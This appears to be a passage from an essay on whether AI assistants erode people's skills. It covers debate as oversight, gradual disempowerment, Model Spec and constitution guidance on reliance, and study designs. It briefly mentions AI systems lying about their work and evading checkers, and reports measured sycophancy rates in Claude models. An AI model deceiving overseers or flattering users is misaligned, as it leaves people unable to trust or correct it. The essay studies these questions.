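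However, better experts may still be far too weak to check AI's work. Even Shin Jinseo needed two handicap stones to beat KataGo. If AI systems become that much better than people at programming or biology, a reviewer who catches slightly more errors may make little difference.

The best reply is that judging can be easier than doing, especially with a machine's help. In debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Suppose two Go programs disagree about whether a group of stones will survive. They play out the position, and the judge only has to recognise when the group is clearly alive or dead. The judge's skill still matters, even though she could never beat either program, because a professional might see this after ten moves while a beginner might need forty.

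It is unclear how far human expertise can keep helping as AI systems improve. If AI systems disagree about a new drug, humans may be unable to follow the decisive step, and the more persuasive system may win. Human expertise probably helps most while AI systems are only somewhat better than the people who check them, or better at some parts of the work and worse at others. Beyond that, people will depend more on proof checkers such as Lean and on other AI systems.

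If an AI company needs 500 good reviewers, it can pay 500 people to practise without AI and leave everybody else's assistant alone. But it needs experienced people to recruit, because practice time can't quickly replace twenty years of experience. Senior engineers and lawyers learned much of what they know by doing junior work, which AI increasingly does. Fan cites economic models in which automating entry-level tasks stops juniors from picking up tacit skill, the kind people learn on the job and can't easily write down, as well as early evidence that firms adopting AI hire fewer juniors.

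### Losing control without a takeover

A gradual loss of competence could also weaken people's control over institutions, even if no AI system seizes power or deceives anyone. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. A government that depends on workers for taxes, and on soldiers and officials to carry out its orders, has to keep enough of them content. If AI systems do that work, the government can ignore those people. Changes in one area can also speed up changes in another, for example when firms that no longer need many workers use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them.

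Skill matters less to this argument than it may seem to. People lose influence because institutions stop needing them, which could happen even to a highly skilled population.

Competence does matter for whether people can change course. Suppose a city lets an AI system plan its roads, and over ten years its engineers retire or move to other work. The council still votes on every plan, but if the councillors dislike one, they have nobody who can draw up an alternative or tell them whether the system's objections to their own ideas are sound. They have lost much of their practical power to decide, even though they keep the legal power.

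Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied on the forum LessWrong that he doubted such a failure would occur if developers could cheaply align each AI system with their intentions. The councillors could then ask a trustworthy AI of their own to criticise the plan and warn them if they were losing control. Kulveit and colleagues think competition could still cause trouble, because a city or company that keeps stopping to let people decide may fall behind one that doesn't.

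If Greenblatt is right, ordinary alignment work protects people most, and their own expertise is a second safeguard in case that work partly fails. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, more capable citizens would help, but removing the competitive pressure would require changes to laws and institutions. Neither view gives much reason to think that a better tutoring mode would prevent disempowerment.

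Fan gives a more specific reason for concern. When technology displaced workers in the past, society recovered mainly through education, which taught the next generation the skills that the new economy needed. When earlier machines took over simpler mental work, schools moved on to harder work, but students can now delegate that too. In 574,740 student conversations with Claude, creating something accounted for 39.8% of what students delegated and analysis for 30.2%. Those records contain no test results, so they can't show whether the students lost anything. Fan concludes that no existing evidence justifies a claim about whole populations in either direction.

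### Would schools and employers do it better?

Developers can build an assistant that waits for an attempt, gives reliable feedback and lets people explore alternatives. They can't organise a tournament that bans AI, or make people want to win it. Schools, employers and professional bodies can come closer to doing both. A school can hold supervised exams, a hospital can schedule days without AI, and a profession can require a test without AI before it renews a licence. These institutions also know better than an AI company which skills matter. A hospital, for example, can judge whether its endoscopists must be able to work without AI.

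They may not need a special model. As Fan points out, any organisation that deploys an ordinary model could add guardrails like those of the Turkish tutor.

But institutions control only part of what people do. Coursework makes up about one in eight conversations on a major assistant platform, according to Fan, and a pupil at home can use whichever assistant she likes. Fan also cites a study by Rismanchian and colleagues of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and their results improved on unsupervised work but declined on supervised tests of retention. Other changes could have contributed, but we would expect this pattern if students were using AI to avoid practice. A supervised exam reveals the loss only after a student has missed months of practice, and adults teaching themselves often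 have no exam at all.

Schools and employers therefore seem better placed to decide which skills people must show without AI, and developers to make practising those skills easier.

### Lost users and lost research time

A developer that withholds answers may lose its users to one that doesn't. OpenAI (2025) relied on this kind of pressure in an earlier version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. It gave businesses that build on its models wide latitude, trusting that those with overly restrictive rules for users would be "less competitive in an open market". An assistant that insists on giving hints instead of answers could be restrictive in this way. If a student leaves it and gets the answer elsewhere, the developer loses a customer without having helped her learn.

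Developers sometimes train their models not to give users what they want in the moment. OpenAI treats emotional reliance on ChatGPT as a safety risk, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, and has trained the model to discourage exclusive attachment to it. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear, in 9% of conversations where they sought guidance and in 25% of those about relationships. The company then created training examples from the situations where this happened most. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and it also improved in other areas.

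This shows that developers can reduce a model's tendency to please people, but loss of skill is a harder problem. Flattery appears in the conversation, so a developer can find examples and write better replies. But a programmer's conversation with an AI may look excellent even if she can no longer do the same work alone six months later. People may also mind losing flattery less than being refused the answer they came for.

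A researcher who spends a year studying how people learn from AI can't spend that year on deception or misuse, where a single failure might do far more harm. Better-educated users would also offer little protection against a capable system that lies about what it has done.

Most of these studies would take few people away from work on deceptive AI, because psychologists, education researchers and economists could run them. Some experiments would also help with that work. For example, researchers could plant errors in AI-written code and compare how many of them engineers find before and after a year of working with AI. The results would show whether the engineers were losing skill and whether their employer could still rely on them to catch a deceptive system. For alignment researchers, such experiments deserve priority over studies of homework.

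### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they want

Both companies already accept some responsibility for their users' long-term interests. Anthropic trains Claude with a constitution, a long description of the values and behaviour it intends. Under the January 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Claude should not flatter people or try to make them depend on it. Reliance can be fine if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for instance, may or may not want to learn programming.

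This test works well for the tenant and the biologist. It is harder to apply to a one-line request for code from a stranger, who could be a shop owner needing a website or a student preparing for an exam. Claude would have to ask or guess from the context.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, organising it around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". The phrase doesn't necessarily mean unassisted skill. A tenant who sends her landlord a good letter that GPT wrote has acted for herself, even if she couldn't have written it alone.

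The new Spec also addresses conflicts between what people want now and what they might want later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". The passage also warns that a model which privately decides what someone really wants undermines that person's agency, "risking paternalism or worse". If a user is about to send an angry email, GPT can point out that she may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

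By that standard, GPT could tell a student that trying the problem herself would prepare her better for the exam, and then give her the answer if she still wanted it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples are too obvious to give much guidance on difficult cases. The angry email is fairly easy, since a brief warning is almost no burden. A harder case would be a student with an essay due at midnight and an exam on the same subject next week.

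OpenAI added its guidance on supporting agency to the Model Spec as a default. Constantin reports that users and developers can change most of the Spec's rules, with firm limits only where people need protection. In the 2025 version, OpenAI explained that it preferred instructions users could easily override, to avoid being paternalistic. OpenAI now says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models must also understand people's intentions and values, so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

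OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and the current online edition of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* warns that "Claude’s behavior might not always reflect the constitution’s ideals". Anthropic's sycophancy figures are direct evidence of such failures, though they come from models it has since replaced. GPT-5.2 interrupted Teo and colleagues' simulated student far too often, but it predates the new Spec, so that result is a baseline rather than a measure of how well OpenAI's models now comply.

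Anthropic has also studied how conversations with Claude might disempower people. Its researchers looked for the potential to distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and treated reliance and dependency as something that could make such distortion worse. They distinguished a person who asks whether to send a message now from one who delegates all her decisions. This research is closer to Kulveit and colleagues' concern than research on sycophancy is, but it doesn't measure skill, since a programmer could hand all her coding to Claude without holding any distorted beliefs. Neither company seems to have published a test of whether ordinary use of its assistant leaves people more or less able to work without it.

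### Measuring, offering a choice and setting a default

Most of the objections hardly apply to measurement. A developer that tests volunteers before and after a year of use withholds nothing from them, and schools and employers could use the results to decide where to require work without AI. Better studies would also fill a gap, since only 21% of the 56 studies in a review of AI and learning that Fan cites had enough participants to meet minimum standards of statistical power. The main drawbacks are the expense and the risk to users' privacy. A company also has little reason to publish evidence that its product makes people less capable, so independent researchers would need access to the data, perhaps as a condition of selling to public schools.

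Offering a choice also respects people who only want the answer, but they have to choose well when the answer is one click away, as the chess club players had to. Developers could let people choose in advance instead. A student might set her assistant on Sunday to ask for an attempt before it helps with chemistry, and allow herself to change the setting only after a day's delay. ChatGPT's study mode lets her switch it off in the middle of a problem. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a commitment would improve learning, but it would at least favor what she decided after thinking about it over what she wants when she is impatient.

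Defaults affect people who never choose a setting. Suppose that out of 100 people who ask a general assistant for help with a task, 80 just want it done and 20 want to learn. Starting with a hint makes the 80 ask again, while starting with the answer takes away the 20's chance to try first unless they remember to ask for it. For most requests, it therefore makes sense to give the answer and offer to explain it. On school accounts the proportions may well be reversed, and the school can make hints the default.

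Making users' later skill a training goal for every model is the hardest proposal to justify at present. Developers would first need a measure of skill that a model couldn't game and a way to tell which abilities each person wants to keep. Without those, training could produce an assistant that withholds help and teaches users nothing.
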